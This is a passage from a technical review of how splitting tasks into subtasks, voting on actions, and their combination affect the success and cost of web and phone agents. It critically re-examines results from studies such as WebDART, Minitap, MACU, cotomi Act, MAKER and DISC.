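$$P_{\text{unchecked}} = q^k, \qquad P_{\text{checked}} = \left[1-(1-q)^2\right]^k$$

If an agent has a probability $q$ of 80% of completing each of four subtasks, it completes the whole task 41% of the time. Checking after each subtask and retrying a failed one once raises this to 85%. Checking only at the end and retrying the whole task once gives 65%. If the check wrongly passes 15% of failed subtasks, the 85% falls to 77%. The calculation also assumes that a failed subtask leaves the website in a state from which the agent can try again.

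Subtask completion seems to track progress. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) used GPT-5.2-Codex to judge which subtasks its agent had completed in each run on a set of WebArena tasks. For a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had completed the larger share of its subtasks about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The judge read finished runs, so this result doesn't show that an agent can check its own subtasks equally well while it works.

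### Four ways to split one task

Suppose a user wants to find the three most-reviewed home audio products priced between $1,000 and $9,999 at each of two online shops. A scaffold could split this task in four ways.

| Split | First piece of work | Later pieces | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into ordered steps | Open the Home Audio category in the first shop | Set the price range, find the top three, repeat in the second shop | A plan that a model rewrites as facts come in |
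| By kind of work | Visit the listing pages in both shops | Extract names, prices and review counts, then filter and sort them with a program | Saved pages, then a data file |
| By role | Write a list of subgoals | At each step, decide what to do, then turn the decision into a click or keystroke | The current subgoal and the decision |
| Into independent parts | Search both shops at the same time, with one sub-agent in each | Combine the two lists | Written instructions and results |

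Only the last design needs several browsers. The others divide the thinking among model calls but still act on one page at a time.

### An ordered plan, rewritten after every step

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to plan and another to act. In one example, the task is to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project. The first plan has two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the plan and the page's HTML, then clicks. It then deletes HTML it no longer needs.

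The first plan can't name the top contributor because the agent hasn't opened the list of contributors yet. After every action, the planner writes a new plan based on the new page, the earlier plans and the actions so far, so it can add the name of the person to follow once the list is open. The plan therefore also serves as the agent's memory. In the two-shop task, it would hold the first shop's top three products while the agent searches the second shop.

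An untrained model solved 9.85% of WebArena-Lite tasks on its own and 14.21% with Plan-and-Act. That is a gain of about seven tasks, which could be due to chance if each score comes from one run. The full system reached 57.58%, but it also uses training for both models, replanning and written reasoning, so its score doesn't show how much splitting the task contributes.

### Navigation, extraction and execution

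In *WebDART*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that agents fail at long tasks because they browse, remember and calculate all at once. WebDART gives the same model one kind of work at a time.

1. The model writes a separate objective for navigation, extraction and execution. It leaves filtering, sorting and ranking to the last stage, so that navigation only has to reach every page that might matter.
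2. The agent browses, and the scaffold saves each page. At every step the model checks whether the page offers a shortcut, such as a price filter, and if so rewrites the navigation objective.
3. One model call picks the relevant saved pages. Further calls extract the required fields from each page into a data file.
4. The model writes and runs a Python program on the data, and repairs the program if it crashes. If the task ends with an action, such as posting a summary, a short browsing run carries it out.

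A router skips stages that a task doesn't need. Posting "Hello, world!" in a forum, for example, requires no extraction.

The main test was WebChoreArena, which uses WebArena's websites but has longer tasks that require arithmetic and memory across pages. The scores below are averages over four sites.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| BrowserGym | 21.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
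| AWM | 22.4% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| AgentOccam | 21.6% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| WebDART | 31.2% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

AgentOccam is the closest comparison because its browsing agent resembles WebDART's. WebDART beat it by 7.2 to 9.6 points, depending on the model. SteP also divides the work, using several sub-policies, but it did worst with all three models, so splitting alone doesn't guarantee a gain. WebDART's lead also varied by site: with GPT-5, it beat the best baseline by 13.7 points on the shop but by only 1.5 on GitLab.

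The GPT-4o score in the table comes from a version that never revised its plan. Replanning raised the four-site average from 15.2% to 18.0%. About two thirds of that gain came from the shop, where success rose from 18.8% to 26.5% and the average number of browsing steps fell from 32.9 to 18.2. On the other three sites, success rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

Some of WebDART's lead may come from the Python program, since a program counts and sorts more reliably than a model that reads a long prompt. Yang and colleagues do not report results for an undivided agent with the same tool, which would separate the effect of the program from the effect of splitting the task. They also ran WebDART on the original WebArena tasks with decomposition switched off. It scored 48.1% and AgentOccam scored 46.6%, but because WebDART didn't split these tasks, the result doesn't show that splitting is harmless on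 easy tasks.

### Planner, decider and executor

The most controlled test of decomposition was run on phones. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes Minitap, an Android agent with five model roles. A planner writes an ordered list of subgoals, and a tracker records which are complete. Another role captures the state of the phone, which seldom requires a model call. A decider chooses the next action, and an executor turns it into taps and keystrokes. Minitap also has several safeguards, such as reading typed text back from the screen.

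Favreau and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran each version twice on 90 AndroidWorld tasks.

| Version | Success rate | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.4% | |
| Without decomposition | 53.3% | −26.1 (−35.6 to −16.7) |
| Without the final check of the goal | 76.1% | −3.3 (−10.6 to 3.3) |
| Without combined screenshot and text input | 76.1% | −3.3 (−10.6 to 3.3) |
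| Without the check of typed text | 78.9% | −0.6 (−7.2 to 6.7) |
| Without the loop detector | 80.0% | 0.6 (−5.0 to 6.1) |
| One agent without any of these | 41.7% | −37.8 (−47.8 to −27.8) |

Removing strict one-at-a-time execution or the agent's notepad made no significant difference either. Only decomposition made a significant difference on its own, and its effect is far too large to be due to chance.

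However, the version without decomposition merges all five roles into one agent, so it loses the subgoal list, the separate contexts and the division between deciding and executing at once. The experiment therefore can't show which loss matters most. It also tested phone apps, so its results may not apply to websites.

The failure counts suggest that shorter contexts don't explain the whole gain from splitting. The bare single agent failed 105 of its 180 runs. With help from two model judges, Favreau and colleagues traced only 12 of these failures to context problems, such as losing track of completed steps. Fixing all 12 would have raised that agent's success rate by less than seven percentage points. Another 31 failures came from misreading the screen or missing the target, and 20 from loops. Either a focused prompt also helps with these errors, or the labels miss some of the underlying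 causes.

On these tasks, the planner doesn't need to be a strong model. When Favreau and colleagues gave every role except the decider to a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate stayed at about 79%, but it fell to 10.0% when they downgraded the decider as well.

The large gain disappeared on short tasks. On 62 exercises with simple web widgets, run on the phone, Minitap succeeded 70.2% of the time with decomposition and 78.2% without it. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 18.5 points to a gain of 2.4, so splitting may have lowered the success rate.

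### Sub-agents that work in parallel

Koh and colleagues call their system MACU. A manager model divides the task among sub-agents that can run at the same time.

1. The manager reads the task and a screenshot, and writes a dependency graph. Each node is a subtask, and the links show which subtasks must finish before others can start. The graph always ends with a step in which the manager combines the results.
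2. The scaffold starts the subtasks that are ready, up to four at once. Each sub-agent has its own virtual machine, which may be a copy of an earlier one.
3. When a sub-agent finishes, the manager reads its reply and last screenshots. It can ask the sub-agent to continue, and it chooses which files to keep for later subtasks.
4. The manager can then add, rewrite, remove or cancel subtasks. Each task has a budget of ten such changes.

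Much of the manager's prompt covers when not to split a task. If the user asks for the cheapest hotel in New York, one sub-agent should search one booking site, not four sites in parallel, because the user didn't ask for a comparison. Comparing the price of a pair of headphones at Amazon and Best Buy justifies two sub-agents. Under the prompt, the manager should prefer a few large subtasks and keep a sequential task whole. For a short request, it should usually pass on the user's own words instead of specifying which menus and buttons to use.

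All sub-agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B. Koh and colleagues tested both Qwen3.6-27B and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager. WebTailBench has 609 web tasks, many of which span several sites, and Odysseys has 200 long tasks based on real browsing.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MACU, same model as manager | MACU, Opus 4.6 as manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8%, 27 min | 44.9%, 14 min | 48.5%, 21 min |
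| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2%, 19 min | 52.4%, 24 min | 55.6%, 34 min |
| WebTailBench | 20.8%, 39 min | 23.8%, 61 min | 29.5%, 55 min |
| Odysseys | 8.5%, 162 min | 32.0%, 116 min | 34.0%, 110 min |

The times are medians per task. On Odysseys, the gain is more than six standard errors and barely depends on the choice of manager, so it is strong evidence for the design itself. On WebTailBench, most of the gain appeared only with Opus 4.6, which suggests that much of it came from adding a stronger model. The gains on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web could be due to chance.

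Tasks that require the same search in several places improved most. On WebTailBench's price comparisons, success rose from 3.7% to 33.9%. Running subtasks in parallel mainly saves time. On the easy Odysseys tasks, running up to four sub-agents at once instead of one cut the median time from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes, not counting delays from the model servers. Success rose from 53.3% to 60.4%.

MACU often retries a task instead of splitting it. On Online-Mind2Web, its first graph averaged 2.1 nodes, typically one subtask and the final summary. By the end of the run, the graph averaged 4.3 nodes because the manager had added new attempts, such as opening a URL directly after a search form stalled. Any gain on this benchmark probably comes more from these new attempts than from decomposition.

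### Parallel and sequential tasks

A split system usually gets more computation than a single agent, which makes the comparison uneven. Kim and colleagues gave both the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total, so each member of a team got fewer. They tested nine models and four kinds of team:

- agents that work alone and have their answers joined together;
- agents that report to a coordinator;
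- agents that debate with each other;
- a mixture of coordination and debate.

The table shows the change in average success for the best and worst kind of team, relative to a single agent.

| Tasks | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with many tools | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
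| Planning in a crafting game | −39.1% | −70.0% |

These are relative changes. In absolute terms, success in financial analysis rose by 28 percentage points, from 34.9% to 63.1%. On the web tasks, the best team raised success by less than three points, from 31.8% to 34.7%.

In finance, one agent can read regulatory filings while another looks for news. The crafting game has no such independent work. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used rounds that a single agent would have spent on the task.

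Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance when a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is a rough tendency at best. In their data, the debating team still improved slightly on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. In the phone experiment, decomposition added 26 points to an agent that succeeded 53.3% of the time. Minitap's parts didn't have to share a fixed number of rounds, which may explain some of the disagreement. The 45% figure therefore applies mainly when a developer has a fixed budget to divide.

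### Training the decomposer

Most planners are general models that have never learned which plans work for a particular agent. Mondal and Wang trained a planner and an actor together, starting from two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They first used GPT-5.2-Codex to write a list of subtasks for each of about 76,000 recorded tasks on computers, phones and websites. The planner learned to predict these lists from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the actor learned to follow them.

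Both models then practised on WebArena tasks. For each task, the planner wrote $K = 3$ plans and the actor tried each plan $M = 7$ times. If $R_{i,j}$ is 1 when attempt $j$ at plan $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, and $S_i$ is the average for plan $i$, the learning signals are

$$A^{\text{actor}}_{i,j} = R_{i,j} - S_i, \qquad A^{\text{planner}}_i = S_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i'=1}^{K} S_{i'}$$

The actor learns from comparisons between attempts that follow the same plan, and the planner learns from comparisons between its plans. If the three plans are each tried seven times and succeed five, two and two times, the first plan gets a signal of +0.29 and the other two get −0.14.

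On 154 WebArena tasks adapted for agents that work from screenshots, the versions achieved the following success rates, averaged over four rounds.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and actor trained together | 37.2% |
| Actor alone, 7 practice runs per task | 35.2% |
| Actor alone, 21 practice runs per task | 34.9% |
| Planner and actor without practice | 35.1% |
| Only the actor practised, with a fixed planner | 33.4% |
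| A single 32-billion-parameter agent | 24.0% |

Mondal and Wang emphasise the 13.2-point lead over the much larger agent, but the small actor had most of that lead without any planner. The planner added only 2.0 to 2.3 points, or about three tasks, and they caution that a difference this small could reflect variation between runs. The joint system beat the actor with seven practice runs by 11.8 points on forum tasks, but did slightly worse on the shop and map tasks.

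### How splitting fails

Many bad plans come from a model that hasn't yet seen the relevant page. One WebDART task asked how many posts a certain user had made in each forum. The agent first planned to go through every forum in alphabetical order, then replanned when it found a link on the user's profile page to a list of all the posts. Erdogan and colleagues had the same problem when preparing training data. Plans from a model without access to the website often didn't match how the site worked, so they had the model derive plans from recorded runs instead.

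Koh and colleagues measured the effect of revising the plan on 36 desktop tasks, with a small model as the worker. The single agent solved nine tasks, and MACU solved ten when the manager could not change the graph. MACU solved 17 when the manager could make five changes and 21 when it could make ten. Without revision, the initial split helped very little here. Mondal and Wang's planner works only from the first screenshot and can't revise its plan, which may be one reason it added so little.

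Subtasks can also be unnecessary or overlap, as they did in the crafting game. Overlap can hurt performance on the web too. The team whose agents worked alone combined their findings without comparing them first, and it did 35% worse than a single agent at finding information. Kim and colleagues report that such teams amplify errors of all kinds 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

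Facts can get lost or distorted when one session hands over to the next. A MACU sub-agent receives only its own instruction, so the manager has to copy into it every name, price and address that the sub-agent will need. In one recorded run, the task was to find short-haired dogs for adoption that get on with children and cats. The first instruction listed these conditions correctly. When that attempt ran out of time, the manager wrote a web address that also filtered for dogs that get on with other dogs. Two later instructions treated this extra filter as part of the search, which could have hidden suitable dogs.

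Hand-overs also cause trouble at the end of a run. The model that combines the results can't tell which ones are reliable, so MACU prompts its manager to disconnect failed subtasks from the final step once another subtask has found the answer. In WebDART, the extraction stage reads only the pages that an earlier call selected. If that call leaves out a listing page, the program will correctly sort an incomplete list and return the wrong top three.

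Finally, sub-agents that log in to the same account can interfere with each other, just as whole attempts at a task can. One might empty the shopping cart while another is checking out. MACU's manager may also start a second attempt at a subtask while the first is still running, which is harmless for a price lookup but risky for an order.

None of these studies measured how often such conflicts occur, and many of their web tasks only involve gathering information. Koh and colleagues say that real use would require user authorisation and confirmation of risky actions. A simple precaution is to let several sub-agents read from an account but only one make changes to it. Minitap avoids the problem on a single phone by running actions in order and cancelling the rest of a batch if one fails.

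## Do action selection and task decomposition work better together?

There is little evidence that voting on actions and splitting tasks reinforce each other on the web. cotomi Act, a browser agent from the Japanese company NEC, uses both and beat the human baseline on part of WebArena, but its developers did not test each method separately. Voting works extremely well on the tiny steps of a puzzle with a known solution. In the closest test on websites, sampling plans as well as actions did no better than voting on actions alone.

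### What cotomi Act gained

cotomi Act votes on up to about five candidate actions at each step, and the model itself decides whether to split the task. If it writes a plan with several independent goals, the scaffold starts a sub-agent for each goal, and these work in parallel. If the plan has a single goal, the agent carries on alone.

Oyamada and colleagues report success rates with and without these two methods, for all of WebArena and for the subset that the students attempted. The task counts below are calculated from those percentages. The last column is valid only if the scores for the subset and the full benchmark come from the same runs.

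| Version | 179-task human subset | All 812 tasks | The other 633 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without voting or splitting | 76.5% (137 tasks) | 74.4% (604 tasks) | 73.8% (467 tasks) |
| With both | 80.4% (144 tasks) | 75.7% (615 tasks) | 74.4% (471 tasks) |
| Gain | 7 tasks | 11 tasks | 4 tasks |

The paper highlights the 80.4% because it exceeds the students' 78.2%, a lead of four tasks. But voting and splitting added 3.9 points on the subset and only 0.6 on the remaining tasks. There is no obvious reason why the subset should benefit more, since many of the remaining tasks are variants of those in it. The gain of 1.4 points on the full benchmark is therefore a better estimate of what the extra computation adds.

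Even the seven-task gain on the subset could be due to chance, depending on how many tasks the agent solved only with the two methods and how many it solved only without them. A paired test would give p = 0.04 if these numbers were eight and one, and p = 0.07 if they were nine and two. In Gan and colleagues' test of written hints, two versions of one agent disagreed on 34 of 165 tasks. With that much disagreement, a seven-task gain on the subset would give a p-value of about 0.3. cotomi Act is more reliable than that agent, so its versions probably disagree less often, but the paper doesn't report on how many tasks they disagreed. On the full benchmark, the 11-task gain would be significant only if the two versions disagreed on at most 25 of the 812 tasks.

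Oyamada and colleagues credit cotomi Act's gain to the vote, which they say reduces random variation at each step. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they turned on voting and task splitting together. They don't report how many tasks the agent split. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a vote over five candidates raised success by 3.6 points without any splitting, though with a weaker agent. Voting alone could therefore explain the gain, but so could splitting or chance.

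To find out whether the methods reinforce each other, a study would have to run four versions of the agent. If $S$ is the success rate of each version, the interaction between the methods is

$$I = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{vote}} - S_{\text{split}} + S_{\text{neither}}$$

A positive $I$ means the combination gains more than the sum of the two separate gains. Measuring $I$ precisely takes many runs. If the runs were independent, one run of each version on all 812 tasks would give $I$ a standard error of about three points, twice cotomi Act's total gain.

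In other ways, the study is more careful than most. It relies on manual checks of every verdict, reports the lower score on all 812 tasks next to the headline figure, and includes a baseline with the same scaffold. The agent's prompts explained only the required answer format, while the earlier agents in the comparison also had hints about how to use each website.

OpAgent, the best earlier agent in the comparison, solved 71.6% of all tasks. The cotomi Act baseline solved 74.4% without voting or task splitting, so about two thirds of the full system's lead over OpAgent came from the rest of the scaffold and the underlying model, which the paper doesn't name. The manual checks may also explain part of the lead, if nobody corrected the other agents' verdicts in the same way.

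### Why smaller subtasks could improve a vote

The argument for combining the methods is that a small subtask leaves fewer sensible actions to choose from. Suppose an agent has to find an online shop's bestsellers for January. At the start, the sampled actions might include opening the Reports menu, searching for "bestsellers" and looking at the dashboard. If the instruction is only to set the end date to 31 January, almost every sampled action will be to type that date into the same field, so the vote is clear after two or three samples. A shorter prompt may also make each sample more likely to be right.

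How much the two methods help each other depends on which steps improve. The table uses two agents from the earlier discussion of voting, each with a 15-step task. In the first row, splitting the task raises the accuracy of every step from 95% to 98%. In the second, it raises the accuracy of two steps from 40% to 60%, while the other 13 stay at 99%. These improvements are invented for illustration.

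| Steps that splitting improves | Neither method | Vote of five | Splitting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, from 95% to 98% | 46% | 98% | 74% | 99.9% |
| Two hard steps, from 40% to 60% | 14% | 10% | 32% | 47% |

In the first row, both methods correct the same occasional errors, so splitting adds almost nothing once voting is in use. In the second, voting alone makes results worse because most samples are wrong on the hard steps. Once splitting makes the right action the most common one, voting selects it more often than a single sample would. The interaction is about −26 points in the first row and +19 in the second. The combination is therefore most promising when a clearer subtask changes which action is most common among the samples.

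### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used splitting and voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with $D$ disks has $2^D-1$ moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models usually succeed with up to five or six disks and fail almost completely with more.

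The MAKER system uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy that always works. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model must move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it must make the only legal move of a larger disk. The model returns its move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt.

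MAKER doesn't draw a fixed number of samples. It keeps sampling until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If a sample is right with probability $p$ and all wrong samples give the same answer, the chances of getting one step right and all $s$ steps right are

$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}, \qquad P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$$

When the vote is reliable, the rule takes about $k/(2p-1)$ samples on average. With $k = 3$ and $p$ at 95%, it takes 3.3 samples and is wrong 0.015% of the time. A fixed vote of five uses more samples and is wrong 0.12% of the time. With $p$ at 60%, the rule takes about eight samples and is still wrong 23% of the time. With $p$ below one half, a larger $k$ makes errors more likely, just as more votes do in any majority vote between two answers.

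The table gives the smallest $k$ for a 95% chance of completing the whole task.

| Step accuracy | 15 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 12 | 20 |

The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. A task that is a thousand times longer needs somewhat more than a thousand times as many samples. The samples for one step can run in parallel, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

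The cost rises much faster if each call has to produce several moves. With $m$ moves per call, two samples count as the same vote only if every move matches, and the total cost is approximately

$$C \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where $c$ is the cost of generating one move. With $p$ at 90%, subtasks of ten moves cost about 2.6 times as much as single moves, and subtasks of 50 moves about 175 times as much, before a small saving from a lower $k$.

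A web agent with best-of-N selection already votes on one action at a time, whether or not the scaffold splits the task, so this formula is not a reason to split web tasks into subtasks. Splitting can improve the votes only by changing which actions are sampled. The formula does suggest that votes on longer outputs, such as whole plans, will be harder to settle if the samples have to match exactly.

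### What happened when the votes disagreed

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and set $k$ to 3. Nearly all steps needed only the first few votes. In an earlier check, the model attempted 10,000 random steps in two independent runs and got no step wrong both times. Voting works best when errors are rare and independent, and the model's errors were rare and close to independent.

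One step needed 18 votes. The top disk on one peg was disk 2, but some samples misidentified it as disk 14, at the bottom of the stack, and proposed moving disk 13 onto that peg. These wrong samples all named the same move but gave different resulting positions. MAKER counts two answers as equal only if both the move and the positions match, so the wrong votes split into two groups, which probably helped the right answer.

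MAKER also discards a reply before counting its vote if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. In the full run, replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The first two votes were also both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Discarding malformed replies reduced these shared errors, while repairing the replies with a program let more shared errors through. A web scaffold could apply the same filter, but the length limit would need testing because a difficult page may need a longer analysis.

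### Why a website is harder

Meyerson and colleagues say their method requires steps small enough that a correct answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. The puzzle meets this condition because the model receives a complete description of the current state and a strategy that allows only one correct move. A web agent, by contrast, may not know which menu leads to a report until it opens the menu, and a search and a category link may both lead to the right product. On a web agent's hardest steps, the most common proposal can be wrong.

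The puzzle also makes the vote easy to plan. Because the correct move is known for every step, the researchers could measure $p$ on a sample of steps and calculate $k$. A web developer would first have to label actions on many pages, and the average accuracy would not show how the agent performs on the few steps that decide the outcome. However, a web agent can often go back after a wrong click, while this experiment allowed no errors, so the agent may need much less accuracy at each step than the puzzle did.

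Some web tasks are more like the puzzle because their steps are known. Oyamada and colleagues let an agent look up written procedures for ordering items from a service catalogue in WorkArena, the business software benchmark. One procedure lists eight steps, from opening the catalogue to copying the request number. The average success rate on these orders rose from 75.0% to 99.2%. The procedures came from successful runs on the same types of order, so the agent had almost exactly the instructions it needed. When an agent is given the steps for such routine tasks, voting may have few errors left to correct.

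### DISC: splitting a solution where new samples may help

In the puzzle, every subtask is one move. *DISC* (Light, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead decides where to divide a solution while the model is writing it. Oyamada and colleagues cite it as a source for their approach to splitting. *DISC* is designed for programs and mathematical solutions, and it requires a scorer that rates each complete solution between 0 and 1, such as a set of tests for a program.

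1. Starting from the text it has kept so far, which at first is only the problem, the model writes complete solutions until their scores add up to a chosen threshold. Easy problems reach it after a few samples and hard ones need more. The program keeps the best solution.
2. The program estimates how likely another sample from this point is to beat the best one. It makes the same estimate for the piece of text it kept most recently.
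3. If the new point looks more promising, the program keeps the beginning of the best solution and lets the model rewrite the rest. If the earlier piece looks more promising, the program shortens that piece and samples from the earlier point.
4. It repeats these steps until a solution passes, the budget runs out or the remaining piece is too short to divide.

One version of the estimate uses the best score $q^*$ at a given point, the average score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

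$$z = \frac{q^*-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad P(\text{improvement}) \approx 1-\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the best solution at two points scores 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2 at both. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, the values of $z$ are 1.5 and 1.0, so the chances of improvement are about 7% and 16%. DISC samples more from the point with the 16% chance. Another version uses the average score alone and gives priority to the point where it is lower.

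The divisions don't have to match steps that a person would recognise. In a solution to a problem about the largest rectangle with a given perimeter, DISC identified the word "which" as an important decision point because it affected how the model continued.

### What DISC achieved

Light and colleagues compared DISC with sampling whole solutions and with dividing them at every line or every token. They tested these methods on 200 competition-level programming problems from APPS, the MATH500 mathematics problems, and 108 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. DISC solved the most problems on all three for the same number of tokens. On MATH500, DISC and the other methods that divided solutions solved similar numbers of problems for the same number of samples, so DISC's advantage over them was mainly that it used fewer tokens.

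DISC's gains were modest in absolute terms. According to its project page (Light and Cheng, 2025), the share of LiveCodeBench problems left unsolved after ten samples fell from 57% to 51%. On the APPS problems, DISC raised a small Llama model's success rate from 1% to 5.5%, or from two problems to 11. The paper reports this as a 550% increase, but it is a 450% increase. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the project page reports a relative gain of over 85% with ten samples, but 33% when both methods used the same number of tokens.

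Choosing where to divide did matter, since versions that picked the point at random or deliberately chose the less promising one did worse. The best results came from keeping only the first 15% to 25% of a piece, because a wrong beginning takes a lot of work to redo. DISC also worked better at low temperatures, whereas sampling whole solutions worked best at 0.6 to 0.8. Low temperatures made the scores less variable, so the program could estimate more reliably where to sample next.

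None of these tests involved a browser. A program can return to any word of a written solution and have the model continue differently, which only requires generating the new text. To do the same on a website, the scaffold would have to restore an earlier page and carry out the rest of the task once for every sample. DISC would then have the same problems as tree search, including purchases it can't undo.

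To work with web agents, DISC would also need a scorer. The main programming experiments used the benchmarks' own tests to choose among solutions, but a web agent has no such tests on a real task. When the model wrote its own tests, DISC still did better than the other methods, but its success rate rose more slowly as it used more tokens.

The DISC results provide little evidence about how well cotomi Act's splitting works. cotomi Act divides a task when the model lists independent goals, while DISC divides a solution according to the scores of many completed samples. Both work on smaller pieces, but DISC's gains come from a search that cotomi Act does not perform.

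### Sampling plans as well as actions

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing the combination on websites. They used a planner and an executor, as in Plan-and-Act. They sampled $P$ plans and $A$ actions for each plan, giving $P \times A$ candidate actions.

| Plans × actions per plan | WebArena-Lite | GoBrowse | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 38.8% | 83.3% | 104,000 |
| 2 × 4 | 43.2% | 80.6% | 731,000 |
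| 4 × 4 | 43.0% | 81.5% | 1.4 million |

On WebArena-Lite, sampling two plans with four actions each raised success by 4.4 points, or about seven tasks. But the same agent without a planner also reached 43.2% with a vote over ten candidate actions, and 42.4% with five, so sampling plans gave no visible gain over sampling actions alone. Doubling the number of plans didn't help either.

On GoBrowse, success fell by 2.7 points, or about nine of 341 tasks, when the agent used two plans and four actions per plan. The drop is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. In another set of GoBrowse results from the same paper, success rose from 82.4% with one plan and one action to 85.3% with four plans and two actions per plan. This gain of about ten tasks could also be due to chance. Together, the results don't clearly show whether sampling plans helps or hurts on these short tasks.

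The table's baseline, listed as one plan and one action, may also have had no planner. Its success rates match, to the decimal, those the paper reports elsewhere for the agent without a planner, although the token counts differ slightly. If it had no planner, the comparison mixes the effect of adding one with the effect of sampling.

With two plans, the vote can tie. Suppose one plan is to search for a wireless mouse and the other is to open the Electronics category. If all four actions for each plan follow that plan, the vote is 4–4. The extra actions make each plan's next step more certain, but they don't help choose between the plans. More plans would make a clear majority possible, but four plans with four actions each did not beat two plans by a meaningful margin on either benchmark.

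This is also a limited test of task decomposition. The planner writes guidance for the next few actions, but the executor still works through one long task, and no subtask goes to a sub-agent with its own context. A fairer test would use tasks that clearly split into parts, such as comparing products in several shops, give each part to a sub-agent, and add voting inside each one.

### Why merging plans did worse

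Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the plans before acting on them, by applying recursive self-aggregation to whole plans instead of single actions. The scaffold sampled eight plans and had the model combine them in groups of four over two rounds. At 40 model calls per step, the agent solved 35.2% of WebArena-Lite tasks. Voting on actions reached 43.2% with ten calls, and a single candidate reached 38.8% with one.

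The result was 35.2% whether an arbiter or a random draw picked the final plan. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is combining the plans rather than the final choice. They suggest that combining adds errors that affect every action that follows from the plan. Another possibility is that the model merges routes that work separately but not together. For example, the agent could get stuck if a plan starts with a search and then refers to a filter found only on the category page. Voting beat merging by about 13 tasks, slightly less than two standard errors, so merging is likely, but not certain, to be worse.

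Models can choose a good way to split a problem on tasks easier than web tasks. In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini propose several ways to divide a long multiplication into two simpler problems, vote on the proposals, and repeat the process for each part. As the required number of votes grew, accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit multiplications and about 95% on six-digit ones. A model can judge such a split from the numbers it is given, but to judge a plan for a website, it may need to know what is on pages the agent hasn't opened.

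## What does the added reliability cost, and what else could the computation buy?

Extra sampling increases token use, cost and waiting time at different rates. Ten candidates per step use about ten times as many tokens as one. With a cached prompt, they may cost only three times as much, and if the scaffold requests them in parallel, the user waits only slightly longer. An arbiter adds one call, but the agent has to wait for it.

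### Why the page dominates the bill

A web agent reads far more tokens than it writes at each step. With one candidate per step, the agent that Lee and colleagues tested on WebArena-Lite used about 96,000 tokens over 8 to 12 steps, or roughly 10,000 per step. Most of these tokens were in the prompt, which contains the whole page. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey by Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), cites a web agent whose raw pages reached 800,000 tokens before the scaffold trimmed them.

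Reading still costs more than writing overall, even though providers charge more for each token the model writes. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on 305 long desktop tasks and calculated the price of each run. Their figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Sol wrote about 40,000 tokens per task, which accounted for $0.79 of the average task's $9.56 cost. Reading screenshots and history therefore made up more than 90% of the cost. For the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, the share was about 90%.

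Sampling another candidate means reading the same page again, which is why token use grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

### How caching changes the price of extra samples

All candidates at one step share the same prompt. A provider can store its processed form and charge less when the next request starts with the same text, which is called prompt caching. If the prompt has $I$ tokens, each reply has $O$ tokens, the prices are $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$, and cached input costs a fraction $d$ of the normal price, then $N$ candidates cost

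$$C_N = I\,c_{\text{in}}\,[1+(N-1)d] + N\,O\,c_{\text{out}}$$

The table uses GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, a 10,000-token prompt and 300-token replies. It assumes that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price and that the arbiter's prompt is also 10,000 tokens long.

| Calls in one step | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
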